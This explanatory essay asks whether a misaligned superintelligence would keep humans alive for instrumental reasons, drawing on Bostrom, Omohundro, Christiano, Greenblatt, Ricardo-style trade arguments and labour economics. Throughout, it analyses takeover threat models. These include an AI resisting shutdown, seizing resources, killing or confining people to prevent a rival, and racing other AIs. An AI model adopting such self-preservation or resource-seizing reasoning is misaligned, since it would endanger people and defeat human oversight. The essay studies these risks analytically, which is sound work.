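# Would a superintelligence have instrumental reasons to preserve humans?

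## What it means to value humans only as a means

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including science, strategy and industry. Nobody has built one. Much of the writing on the danger of building one describes an agent that does not care about people and kills them because they are in its way or because it has another use for the matter and energy they depend on. In a smaller body of writing, others argue that such an agent would keep people alive because they would be useful to it. It might want to trade with them, put them to work, study them, or keep them in case they prove useful later. It might also worry what other powerful agents would think if it killed them.

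All of these are instrumental reasons, and they have to do their work without any help from kindness.

### Ends and means

A thing has final value to an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps the agent get something else it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because then they have what they need. Why is that good? Perhaps because it brings them pleasure. And why is pleasure good? Sooner or later the only answer left is that the thing just is good, and its value does not come from anything further along the chain.

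The encyclopedia article is about what is good, mostly in a moral sense, and not about what an agent wants. An agent could value paperclips as an end even if paperclips were not good in any sense. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (2012) observes that people often confuse the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between goodness a thing has in itself and goodness that comes from outside it. Only the first distinction matters here. Human life may well have worth in itself, but that fact alone does not restrain an agent that treats humans purely as a means.

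Here, an agent is misaligned if its final values give human welfare no weight, or too little to matter. Such an agent is usually pictured as indifferent to people. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known line that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". An agent that hated people would be different, because it would have a negative final value concerning them and might destroy them however useful they were. An agent that cared about people very slightly would be different too. It might spare them if doing so took few enough resources, but it would do so out of that slight concern, not because they were useful.

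### Why the question comes up

Two theses give rise to the problem, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom states both in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls the first the orthogonality thesis, which is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent with great skill at these could use it to count the grains of sand on a beach or compute digits of pi. He allows a few weak exceptions, such as that a very unintelligent system could not have a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

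Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out that killing people is wrong and therefore not do it. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, a correct belief about morality would leave the agent's desires unchanged. If Hume was wrong, the agent might still have a desire strong enough to override what it had learned, or might lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still be a superb planner.

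Whether the thesis holds depends partly on how one defines "intelligence". Someone who takes the word to include reflecting on whether one's goals are worth having can reject the thesis as worded. It is unclear whether that rejection matters much, since the worry is about what a very capable planner would do, whatever one calls it. More importantly, the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom does not claim that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked, though he does think that a simple goal such as computing pi would probably be easier to build in than anything resembling human values. How likely a misaligned superintelligence is remains a separate dispute. The question here is what such an agent would do with us if it existed.

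The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) had already argued for a version of this in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) works through the case of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so being switched off would score very badly by its own measure, and it will try to prevent that. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of them helps with nearly every goal, including chess, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

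Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, yet most people file one because not filing would interfere with many of their other goals. Similarly, saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for saying that its choices are organised to bring that thing about. A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources on checking the count, and on checking those checks, as long as it had no better use for the resources.

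Humans fare badly under both headings that Omohundro stressed, because they might threaten the agent and, as Bostrom notes, they are physical resources. In a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky argued that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost, since the agent gives up whatever else it could have done with the resources they use. Caplan, who reprinted the challenge with his replies, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

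Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Whitby for the view that AIs would have no particular motivation to act against humans. They find this view intuitively appealing but think the theoretical arguments count against it, since an agent can do a great deal of damage while gathering resources without any hostility toward those it harms. They allow that the right design might partly work around such tendencies.

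Instrumental convergence concerns what helps with most goals, so if living humans help with most goals, it gives the agent a reason to look after them. Convergence alone therefore does not settle what happens to people. Bostrom concedes that someone might be able to set things up so that an agent with a goal indifferent to humans does best by promoting human welfare. But he worries that a pi-calculating agent will stop cooperating once it expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it.

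### The preservation test

To say that humans would be useful to a superintelligence is to say very little, because almost everything is useful for something. A better test compares two courses of action. Let B be what the agent gains from having living humans around. Let S be what it would gain from the best substitute, after paying for the substitute; this might be a machine, a record, a simulation, or humans that it makes again later. Let C be the cost of keeping the living humans, counting both the resources they tie up and the risks they pose, minus whatever it would cost to get rid of them. The agent has an instrumental reason, all things considered, to preserve humans only if

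B − S > C.

A firm might own an old printing press that does work worth £100,000 a year and costs £30,000 a year in repairs, power and floor space. An outside supplier then offers to do the same work for £10,000 a year. The firm would clear £90,000 by using the supplier, against £70,000 by keeping the press. In terms of the test, the press yields only £10,000 more than its substitute before upkeep, and its upkeep is £30,000. The firm scraps the press, even though it was earning more than three times its upkeep.

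If the supplier had asked for £45,000, the substitute would have been worth £55,000 to the firm and the difference would have been £45,000, so the firm would have kept the press. It could also have kept the press if dismantling it had been expensive enough. Sometimes a firm can use the old and new machines side by side, and then B − S is what the old one adds to a factory that already has the new one. This case matters for the argument from trade, because its proponents usually claim that humans would add something to what machines produce.

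The inequality contains three separate questions, and much of the disagreement about preservation comes from answering one and assuming the others are answered too.

- **Size.** Are living humans worth anything to the agent, and is it a large amount or a trivial one?
- **Substitutes.** How much of that worth would the agent lose if it used the best alternative instead?
- **Duration.** Does the inequality keep holding as the agent learns more, builds better machines and needs less help?

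The second question is where many of the proposed reasons look weakest, since a superintelligence is by definition good at inventing substitutes. The third is less forgiving than it looks. The firm can pass over the chance to scrap its press every year for fifty years and then scrap it in the fifty-first, and the fifty good years do nothing for the press. Unless something else restrains it, an agent with the power to kill everyone has to find preservation worthwhile at every point at which it might act on the question. (An agent that thinks humans might become valuable later has some reason to wait, which is the argument from option value.)

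### What counts as being preserved

The test also applies to quantities. A firm with forty old presses might keep one for spare parts and sell the rest for scrap. Similarly, a superintelligence could have an excellent reason to keep a thousand people alive but no reason to keep eight billion. Anyone who argues that "humans" would survive therefore needs to specify how many, and in what condition.

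At the good end of the range, people live in large numbers, run their own affairs and flourish. Much further down, the agent keeps a small captive population, as a zoo or laboratory does, and decides what they eat and whether they have children. Further still, it might keep no biological humans and run uploads, software copies of human brains. Or it might keep only records, such as genomes, brain scans and the contents of libraries, perhaps with enough detail to make people again.

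From here on, "preservation" means keeping living humans in existence. The zoo qualifies, but the uploads and records do not. Some people would object that a faithful copy of a person is that person, still alive. They may be right about personal identity, but if uploads would serve the agent's purpose just as well, that purpose gives it no reason to keep anyone with a body. For the test, uploads therefore count as substitutes.

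Each proposed reason supports only some of these outcomes. An agent that wanted to study human behaviour might be content with the zoo. One that cared about its reputation with another powerful agent might have to meet that agent's standard, which could be high or very low. None of the reasons directly implies that people would be free and well off, because an agent that values humans only as a means cares about their condition only as far as it affects their usefulness.

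### Who has made the case

In 1863 Samuel Butler argued that machines would need people to help them reproduce, but the idea has attracted little systematic work since. While Kaj Sotala was preparing the survey that he later published with Yampolskiy, he asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, for arguments that AIs would always need something that humans have. He had planned a category called "They Will Need Us", but it was nearly empty. He already had plenty of citations for the claim that AIs would gain by trading with people. He wanted arguments that destroying humanity would mean losing something essentially irreplaceable, which is the subject of the second of the three questions. The replies included many jokes, some suggestions that human history would be valuable to study, and a reminder that an AI could need humans without the outcome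 being good for them. The published survey has no such category among the reasons it lists for doing nothing about AI risk, though it includes the trade argument under legal and economic controls.

Other writers addressed the machine itself. A contributor named Nelson proposed something similar in 2007 on SL4, an early mailing list about superintelligence, and J. Storrs Hall opened his 2009 book *Beyond AI* with a letter to a future AI. The most extensive attempt is Alexey Turchin's "Message to Any Future AI", written in 2017 and revised in 2021. Turchin imagined his reader as a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an agent with a pointless goal and enormous abilities. He wanted to convince it that preserving human lives was in its own interest, and even that it should spend a very small part of its resources behaving as a benevolent AI would. His message combines several independent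 arguments, so that the failure of one would not undermine the others. He thought of it as a last resort, for use after people had lost control of AI.

In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published a similar but shorter letter that often refers to Turchin. It opens "Dear Computer Superintelligence" and is written mostly for a reader that neither loves nor hates people. The four expected an AI to read the text before it had the power to destroy anyone, and they invited people to spread copies so that the letter would end up in the training data of future systems. They also hoped that some human readers would improve the arguments. It is doubtful that a text like this could change what a superintelligence does, and several early readers told them so. One of them also worried that a machine that took the letter's advice might keep people alive in conditions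 that made their lives not worth living.

The letter has about fifteen headings, and not all of them concern instrumental reasons. The four appeal under one heading to a universal morality that the AI might someday discover. Under another, they ask an AI that is not sentient to give its own preferences less weight than ours. Neither argument would give an agent indifferent to people and morality a reason to preserve humans. The claim most likely to interest such an agent comes near the end, where the four write that keeping humans alive would not require many of its resources.

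## What it would cost to leave humans alive

In the preservation test, C is the cost of keeping living humans. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone and people who expect it to spare at least some of us mostly agree that this would take a tiny fraction of the resources it could eventually own, but they disagree about what follows from that.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, responds to a common reassurance that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone and take the rest. He imagines an AI that encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors, and asks how much sunlight it would give up by leaving a hole for Earth. The fraction is the area of Earth's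 disc divided by the surface area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the AI would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send you that, but he won't. He could make about two billion such gifts before running out of money, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on. Sparing Earth is likewise one of an enormous number of things a superintelligence could do with a tiny share of its resources, and it would need a reason to choose that one in particular.

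A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth (although growing their food in the ordinary way takes far more). Yudkowsky grants that 800 gigawatts would be plenty if the AI wanted us alive.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that solar collectors nearer the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap left to let sunlight reach Earth won't stay lined up by itself. The collectors also give off infrared heat, which would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. The page concludes that sparing Earth is probably possible but would take some effort.

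All of this assumes that the agent has a use for all the sunlight, rather than being content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI with many different wants probably has at least one that a little more energy would always serve. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that wasn't lazy. These arguments are about which AIs are likely to exist, and they could be wrong about a particular one. An agent that had no use for more energy would lose nothing by leaving us our sunlight.

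### How a delay turns into lost galaxies

Leaving Earth its sunlight would deprive an agent with long-term plans of very little energy. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that all the starlight we could ever reach has a total power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the whole Sun supplies only about one part in 10²⁰ of the total. Such an agent would lose much more from delays to its plans.

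This is because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Distant galaxies are receding, and each of them eventually passes a point after which nothing sent from here, including light, can ever catch it. The region still within reach is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, and every year the radius shrinks by about one light-year relative to the galaxies. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small fractional loss of radius causes three times that fractional loss of volume:

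3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this loss to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. The proportions barely change for ships that travel well below the speed of light. But they depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled.

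Sparing people would delay the launch of the AI's ships, because any precaution it took on our behalf would slow its industrial growth. The AI starts out on Earth, and the fastest way to build up its industry would probably wreck the planet for us. For example, it might boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn much of the ground into machinery.

In a reply to Soares's essay on why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He thought keeping Earth habitable enough for people would delay the AI by more like a month than a year. On a view of AI growth that he associated with MIRI and found implausible, the delay would be hours or days, because a faster-growing industry would need less time to make room for humans. Soares had also noted that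 the AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. He estimated, from memory and without checking, that this would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Christiano called this one-time gain a rounding error.

Ryan Greenblatt reached similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy, he described how the AI might do this. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, move people into them, pausing where necessary to keep them alive in the meantime, and then continue expanding. Almost all of the loss would come at the start, and giving the survivors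 an entire star a few decades later would be negligible by comparison, which fits Ord's figures.

Nobody has seen an economy of this kind, so the delays are guesses, but the fraction lost is tiny under most plausible guesses. Even if sparing humans delayed the AI by a century, it would lose only about one part in 50 million of what it could have reached.

Greenblatt suggests in his notes that keeping people only as uploads might take far fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth, which would make uploads attractive to an agent that could use either. But when a commenter questioned the comparison, he said that the delays seemed about equal, since the AI would have to round people up and scan them before they died. If so, an agent that had already decided to round people up and scan them would save few resources by choosing uploads over bodies.

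### What would make it dearer

An AI would use the fewest resources by keeping people alive in shelters while it destroyed everything outside. Preserving Earth's environment as well would mean doing more of the early building in space, which Greenblatt thinks would take less than three extra years and probably less than one. By Ord's arithmetic, that delay would still lose the AI under a billionth of the resources it could reach, but this is many times what the shelters would require. An AI whose reason for keeping people could be met in a shelter would have no reason to give up the extra resources. One commenter argued that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would have to give up much more, because it would have to rescue whole ecosystems.

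Impatience could increase the loss far more. Economists describe impatience with a discount factor, which is the value an agent places on a gain one period from now as a fraction of the value it places on the same gain today. An agent with a yearly factor of 0.99, which is quite patient by human standards, loses about one part in 1,200 of the value of its plans by delaying them all for a month. That is about fifty million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt treats impatience as a real exception to his estimate, though he adds that most impatient AIs would also be less interested in taking over, because much of the value would be lost by the time they finished. They would also be more willing to accept deals from humans.

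The estimates so far also depend on one agent, or a group that can keep agreements, controlling the expansion. If several AIs are racing each other, each has to consider what it would lose to its rivals by delaying. For example, if each AI's industry doubled every month, one that stopped for a month to build shelters would start again at half the size of a competitor that didn't stop, and it could lose the contest as a result. This is true even though the AIs together would lose almost nothing if they all waited. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doubted that there would be drawn-out fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

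### The danger of a rival

C also includes the danger that people pose to the agent. Soares argued in the same essay that humanity, having just built one superintelligence, could build another if left unchecked. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first, but a second superintelligence could be a serious problem for it. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than making every piece of infrastructure robust enough to withstand whatever they built next.

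Suppose, for illustration, that keeping humans alive would take one billionth of everything the agent could have, and that leaving them free would add a one-in-a-million chance that the agent loses everything. If it weighs losses by their probability, the expected loss from that risk is a millionth of everything, a thousand times the loss from the resources humans would use. At Ord's rate of loss, the agent would do better to wait 5,000 years than to run that risk. It could therefore regard our food, land and sunlight as trivial and still kill everyone.

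The million-to-one figure applies to people who are free and have their own laboratories and computers. An agent could instead confine them, take away their advanced chips and watch what they do. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it well below a billionth. Another participant in that exchange suggested that several superintelligent guards for each person would not add much to the energy that the people's own bodies use. If both are right, the danger in the example falls to a billionth at most and the guards add almost nothing. The total is then about two billionths, roughly a five-hundredth of the total for leaving humans free.

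Low estimates of what a superintelligence would give up by leaving humans alive therefore mostly assume that the humans are under guard. Anyone who argues that it would let us run our own affairs because it would lose so little needs to explain why it would accept the larger loss, or why free humans would be no more dangerous than confined ones. The second might be true of an agent so far ahead that no rival we built could ever catch up, but that has to be argued for.

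Confining people also takes some capability, which an AI that has only just seized power may not have. Christiano and Greenblatt both think that a weaker AI might kill a great many people because it could not otherwise be sure of controlling them. But killing is risky while people can still fight back. Greenblatt argued in the LessWrong discussion that an AI steadily building up its power would often gain nothing from early mass killing, since this would provoke a stronger response. The most dangerous period for humans could well be when the AI is strong enough to kill them safely but too weak to confine them easily.

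### How low the bar is

A small fraction of an enormous total can still be a large amount. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that if sparing Earth means giving up one galaxy in a billion, that is still a whole galaxy, and an agent that always wants more galaxies will want that one too. At Ord's rate, a one-month delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cared about people enough to set aside a tiny share of its resources for them, however much it had. He accepted that an agent that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not do this.

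That kind of concern is a final value, though. An agent that values humans only as a means would preserve them only if their advantage over the best substitute were worth more to it than the missing quarter of a galaxy. Once it can build machines to do the work, human labour is very unlikely to be worth that much.

Even a very small benefit could justify a delay if it affected the agent's whole future. Ord notes that a civilisation should accept a year's delay if this improves its chance of success by one part in 5 billion. By the same arithmetic, a patient agent that faced no rivals and had the danger under control should accept a month's delay if having living humans, instead of the best substitute, improved its prospects by more than one part in 60 billion. Something that people know, or a reward from another powerful agent, might conceivably improve its prospects by that much.

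Christiano pointed out that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference for or against preserving humans outweighs them. He listed preferences that would go badly for us, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Nor does the fact that humans need so few resources make B − S positive. If living humans add nothing to what the best substitute provides, then saving even one part in 60 billion is a sufficient reason to get rid of them.

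## Comparative advantage: when trade with a weaker party pays

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would want living humans around comes from economics. Two centuries ago, David Ricardo explained why countries trade by showing that both parties can gain from it even when one is better at everything. If the same holds between a superintelligence and humans, people would always have something to offer. Ricardo's result is correct, but he compared trade only with no trade, and a superintelligence would have other options.

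### Hamburgers and cat videos

A short essay called *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* works through a case with two goods. A human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs far less for both:

| | Energy per hamburger | Energy per video | Hamburgers forgone per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 J | 10,000 J | 1 |
| AI | 5 J | 20 J | 4 |

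The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods, since it uses 1/2,000 as much energy as the human to make a hamburger and 1/500 as much to make a video. Trade is still worthwhile because their opportunity costs, shown in the last column, differ. A human who makes a video gives up one hamburger, whereas the AI gives up four, because it could have made four hamburgers with the same 20 joules. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in videos and the AI has it in hamburgers. Both are better off if they trade each video for between one and four hamburgers.

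Suppose the human and the AI agree to trade two hamburgers for one video. The human would need 20,000 joules to make two hamburgers but only 10,000 to make a video, so trading saves the human 10,000 joules. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make, so it saves 10.

This works however large the gap between them is, as long as the AI isn't better at both tasks by exactly the same factor. But in the terms of the preservation test, trading with the human saves the AI only 10 joules compared with making its own video, while the human ties up 10,000, enough for the AI to make 500 videos. Even if the human worked for nothing, the AI would save only 20 joules. If the AI lost only the trade when a robbery failed, it would do better to attempt one whenever its chance of success was above one in a thousand.

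This gets worse as AI becomes more efficient. An AI twice as efficient at both tasks would save only 5 joules by trading at the same price, but it could use the human's energy to make 1,000 videos.

Ricardo's theorem compares trade with isolation, in which each party lives off its own resources. It assumes that both sides keep what they own, can refuse an offer they don't like, and need few resources to deal with each other. Even the last assumption could fail here. If explaining what kind of video it wanted took the AI more than 10 joules, it would be better off making the video itself. The theorem also leaves out cases where one party might gain more by robbing the other, or by replacing it with a more productive partner that runs on the same resources. The essay concludes that an AI would trade with people whose property was already reliably protected from seizure, but that trade would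 not give them this protection.

Rich countries do trade with poor ones, and mostly don't conquer them. The essay puts this down to features of countries that an AI may not share. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone hundreds of times better. Much of what a conqueror would want consists of infrastructure and a working population, which take time to rebuild and win over. Wars also damage the invader, and a government has to persuade its own elites and public to fight. (A strong party may also prefer to tax a weak one over robbing it outright, and economists have models of when it will.)

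### The argument from scarce computing power

The economics writer Noah Smith made the most widely discussed case that people would keep their economic value in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but argues that it is constrained by the computing power available at any moment, while humans are not. Similarly, a busy executive who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary because her own time is limited.

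Suppose that in an hour, an AI using a certain amount of compute can do either $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of engineering, and a human doctor can do $200 worth of medicine. The AI is five times as productive a doctor, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medicine. Having the AI do the engineering while the human sees the patient is better, because together they produce $2,200.

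Some readers told Smith that comparative advantage would stop mattering once compute became cheap enough. He replied that cheaper AI makes society richer, which creates more for AI to do and so raises the opportunity cost of using it on a lesser task. He argued that comparative advantage therefore applies at any level of abundance. This seems right as long as the AI always has something better to do. But it only shows that the human should see the patient if the human is there anyway, not that the $200 covers the cost of having a human there.

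Smith sees this problem. Humans don't need compute, but they and data centres both need energy and land. If AI's owners can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford food. His example is the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and local households sometimes run short. He doubts people would starve. Energy may never be the main limit on compute, because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy, and most governments would tax or restrict AI before they let their citizens starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he told readers they could take it as an argument for laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

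This is a reasonable position about an economy that humans govern, but it is much less reassuring about a misaligned superintelligence that has taken control. Nobody could tax it or limit its data centres, and it would be unusually good at finding cheaper ways to make chips. Smith assumes that humans own the AI, and he lists AI demanding to own itself among the things worth worrying about.

In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon objects more generally that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not how much anyone is paid for it. Even people who earn too little to live on have a comparative advantage in something. He notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet.

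### What sets the wage

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), models what people earn in an economy where computers can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and where the supply of compute grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. Growth stalls if bottleneck work doesn't keep up, but it can continue indefinitely while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed.

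One might expect the machines to specialise in some bottleneck tasks and leave the rest to people. Restrepo explains why this can't last. The machines would turn out more and more of their own kind of work while the human kind stayed the same, and the human part would hold everything else back. So machines eventually do some of every bottleneck task, although people may carry on working alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output then approaches

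Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Human workers enter the sum as if they were a few more computers. Someone whose job would take 50 units of compute to replicate adds as much as 50 more units would, and in a competitive market earns that much. People in supplementary jobs that machines haven't taken over earn less than the compute cost of replacing them, since otherwise it would pay to replace them.

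So wages don't fall to zero, because compute always has another use. But their level depends on what the machine alternative costs, and nothing in the model ties it to what a person needs to live. The hamburger example has the same limit, because the AI can make a video for 20 joules and will never give more than that for one. Restrepo also notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it ends up making both goods and its own costs set the price. Here that price is four hamburgers per video, which gives the human the whole gain from the trade and leaves the AI no better off than if it had made the video itself. A single superintelligence could bargain much harder than buyers in a competitive market, but it would save at most 20 joules per video.

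An employee is worth keeping for their labour only if the resources that keep them alive couldn't run a computer that does the same job. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. To match that on the body's 100 watts, a computer would need to perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per joule, or a good deal fewer once the energy used to grow food is counted. A better algorithm could also let it do the job with fewer operations.

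Restrepo is more optimistic about workers than this suggests. He proves that total wages would be at least as high as before the machines arrived. If some workers set up a zone without advanced AI and kept producing as before, they would earn their old wages there. If an efficient economy employs them outside the zone instead, they must be producing at least as much outside it. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, and Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone has to compete with the machines for anything else. He expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and points out that people own the land, so they would collect rent on whatever the machines used.

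In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find the benefit to workers "much less assured". They say that materials, space and energy could stay scarce, and warn that the owners of AI might gain so much political power that workers no longer receive what they add to output. A misaligned superintelligence would pose a more extreme version of the same problem. It would have to leave people enough land and energy for the zone to exist and pay rent on the rest, and it could avoid both by getting rid of the people.

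Even if wages stay positive, the share of output that goes to human labour shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that total computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. Eight billion brains, each performing 10¹⁸ operations per second, would be less than one part in 10²⁶ of that. If replicating our work takes roughly as much compute as our brains use, the one part in 60 billion that an agent loses by delaying a month is more than a million billion times what our labour would add at that stage. People would contribute a much larger share early on, when an AI might still depend on them.

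No one could tell from high wages during that early period how long it would last. Smith describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines make human work more valuable until they can do the last remaining task. Machines can then replace people everywhere, and wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero. Restrepo gets a similar drop when a lack of know-how limits automation, and a smoother path when a lack of compute does.

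### What happened to the horses

For centuries, new technology left people as reliant on horses as ever. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that a horse on a canal towpath could pull about 50 times as much as one with a cart, but people shipped so much more that canals did not put horses out of work. Railways cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

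Then cars, lorries and tractors arrived. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) puts the number of horses and mules in the United States at 26.5 million in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960, a fall of 88%. The decline accelerated. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the Department of Agriculture, gives falls of 44% in the two decades to 1940, 46% in the next decade, and 57% in the eight years after that.

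Horses had a comparative advantage throughout. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre means giving up 5 ton-miles of haulage with the horse and 10 with the tractor, so the horse should plough. If a farmer has three acres to plough, giving one to the horse frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on 10 ton-miles is less than the cost of feeding the horse for a day, the farmer does better without the horse.

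Real tractors didn't need an enormous lead for this to happen. Csorba cites a 1943 study which found that tractors cut Southern farmers' operating expenses per acre by up to half on certain jobs they had done with mules. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that wasn't enough to keep horses competitive, because they also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. In 1956 about a third of American farms still used a horse or mule for at least one day's work, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days in the year.

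Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI won't replace people the way engines replaced horses. He thinks engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did, which left horses nothing to specialise in. He expects AI's lead over people to differ greatly from task to task, so people and AI can divide the work. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. He also expects people to spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make, because people own the AIs.

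Specialisation gives Tabarrok's argument little support. In the ploughing example, the tractor is five times better at one job and ten times better at the other, and the farmer still gets rid of the horse. When the stronger party's lead is bigger in some jobs than in others, the weaker party's work is guaranteed to be worth something, but not that it is worth more than their upkeep. Tabarrok accepts part of this, saying that people could produce more and still earn less if automation made the things they produce cheap enough.

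His point about technology is better, because it gives people a way to become more productive as the machines improve, though they might not keep up. In the discussion under the horse essay, its author sketches a model in which capital can go into either equipment for human workers or fully automated production. Assuming, as is usual, that capital contributes about a third of what workers and equipment produce together, wages hold steady only if technology for human workers improves a third as fast as full automation does. If automated production improved by 10% a year, technology for human workers would need to improve by 3.3% a year. If it improved by only 1.5% a year, wages would fall by nearly 3% annually and halve in about 25 years.

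Owning the machines would matter most in an ordinary economy, but it is the first thing humans would lose if a misaligned superintelligence took over. Tabarrok wasn't writing about that case. Without ownership, the people in his account would no longer have the machines' income to spend on human work, and an agent indifferent to humans wouldn't pay extra for a handmade chair.

The number of American horses had recovered to about 9.2 million by 2003, according to an industry estimate that Kilby quotes. People keep these horses mostly for recreation and company. Even during the decline, many farmers kept old animals they were fond of. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, although the share had reached nearly half by 1956. Much of the early decline presumably came from farmers not breeding replacements. A population can shrink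 a long way without anyone setting out to kill it. Some of the horses were saved because people were fond of them, but the agent in question doesn't have that affection for us.

### Why nobody trades with ants

Katja Grace (2023) disputes the common argument that a superintelligence probably wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do a lot of work that we would gladly trade for, such as clearing out pipes, chasing off other insects and mending cracks in places we can't reach. We can't get these services by robbing ants, because robbery would only get us some dirt and a few crumbs.

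She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar. Tempting them away from foraging might take $5. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a carcass, and a small cafeteria probably produces about 50 grams of crumbs. So the ants could keep the cafeteria floor clean for about $5 a day, while a person costs about $35 an hour for light cleaning. Cleaning is also one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

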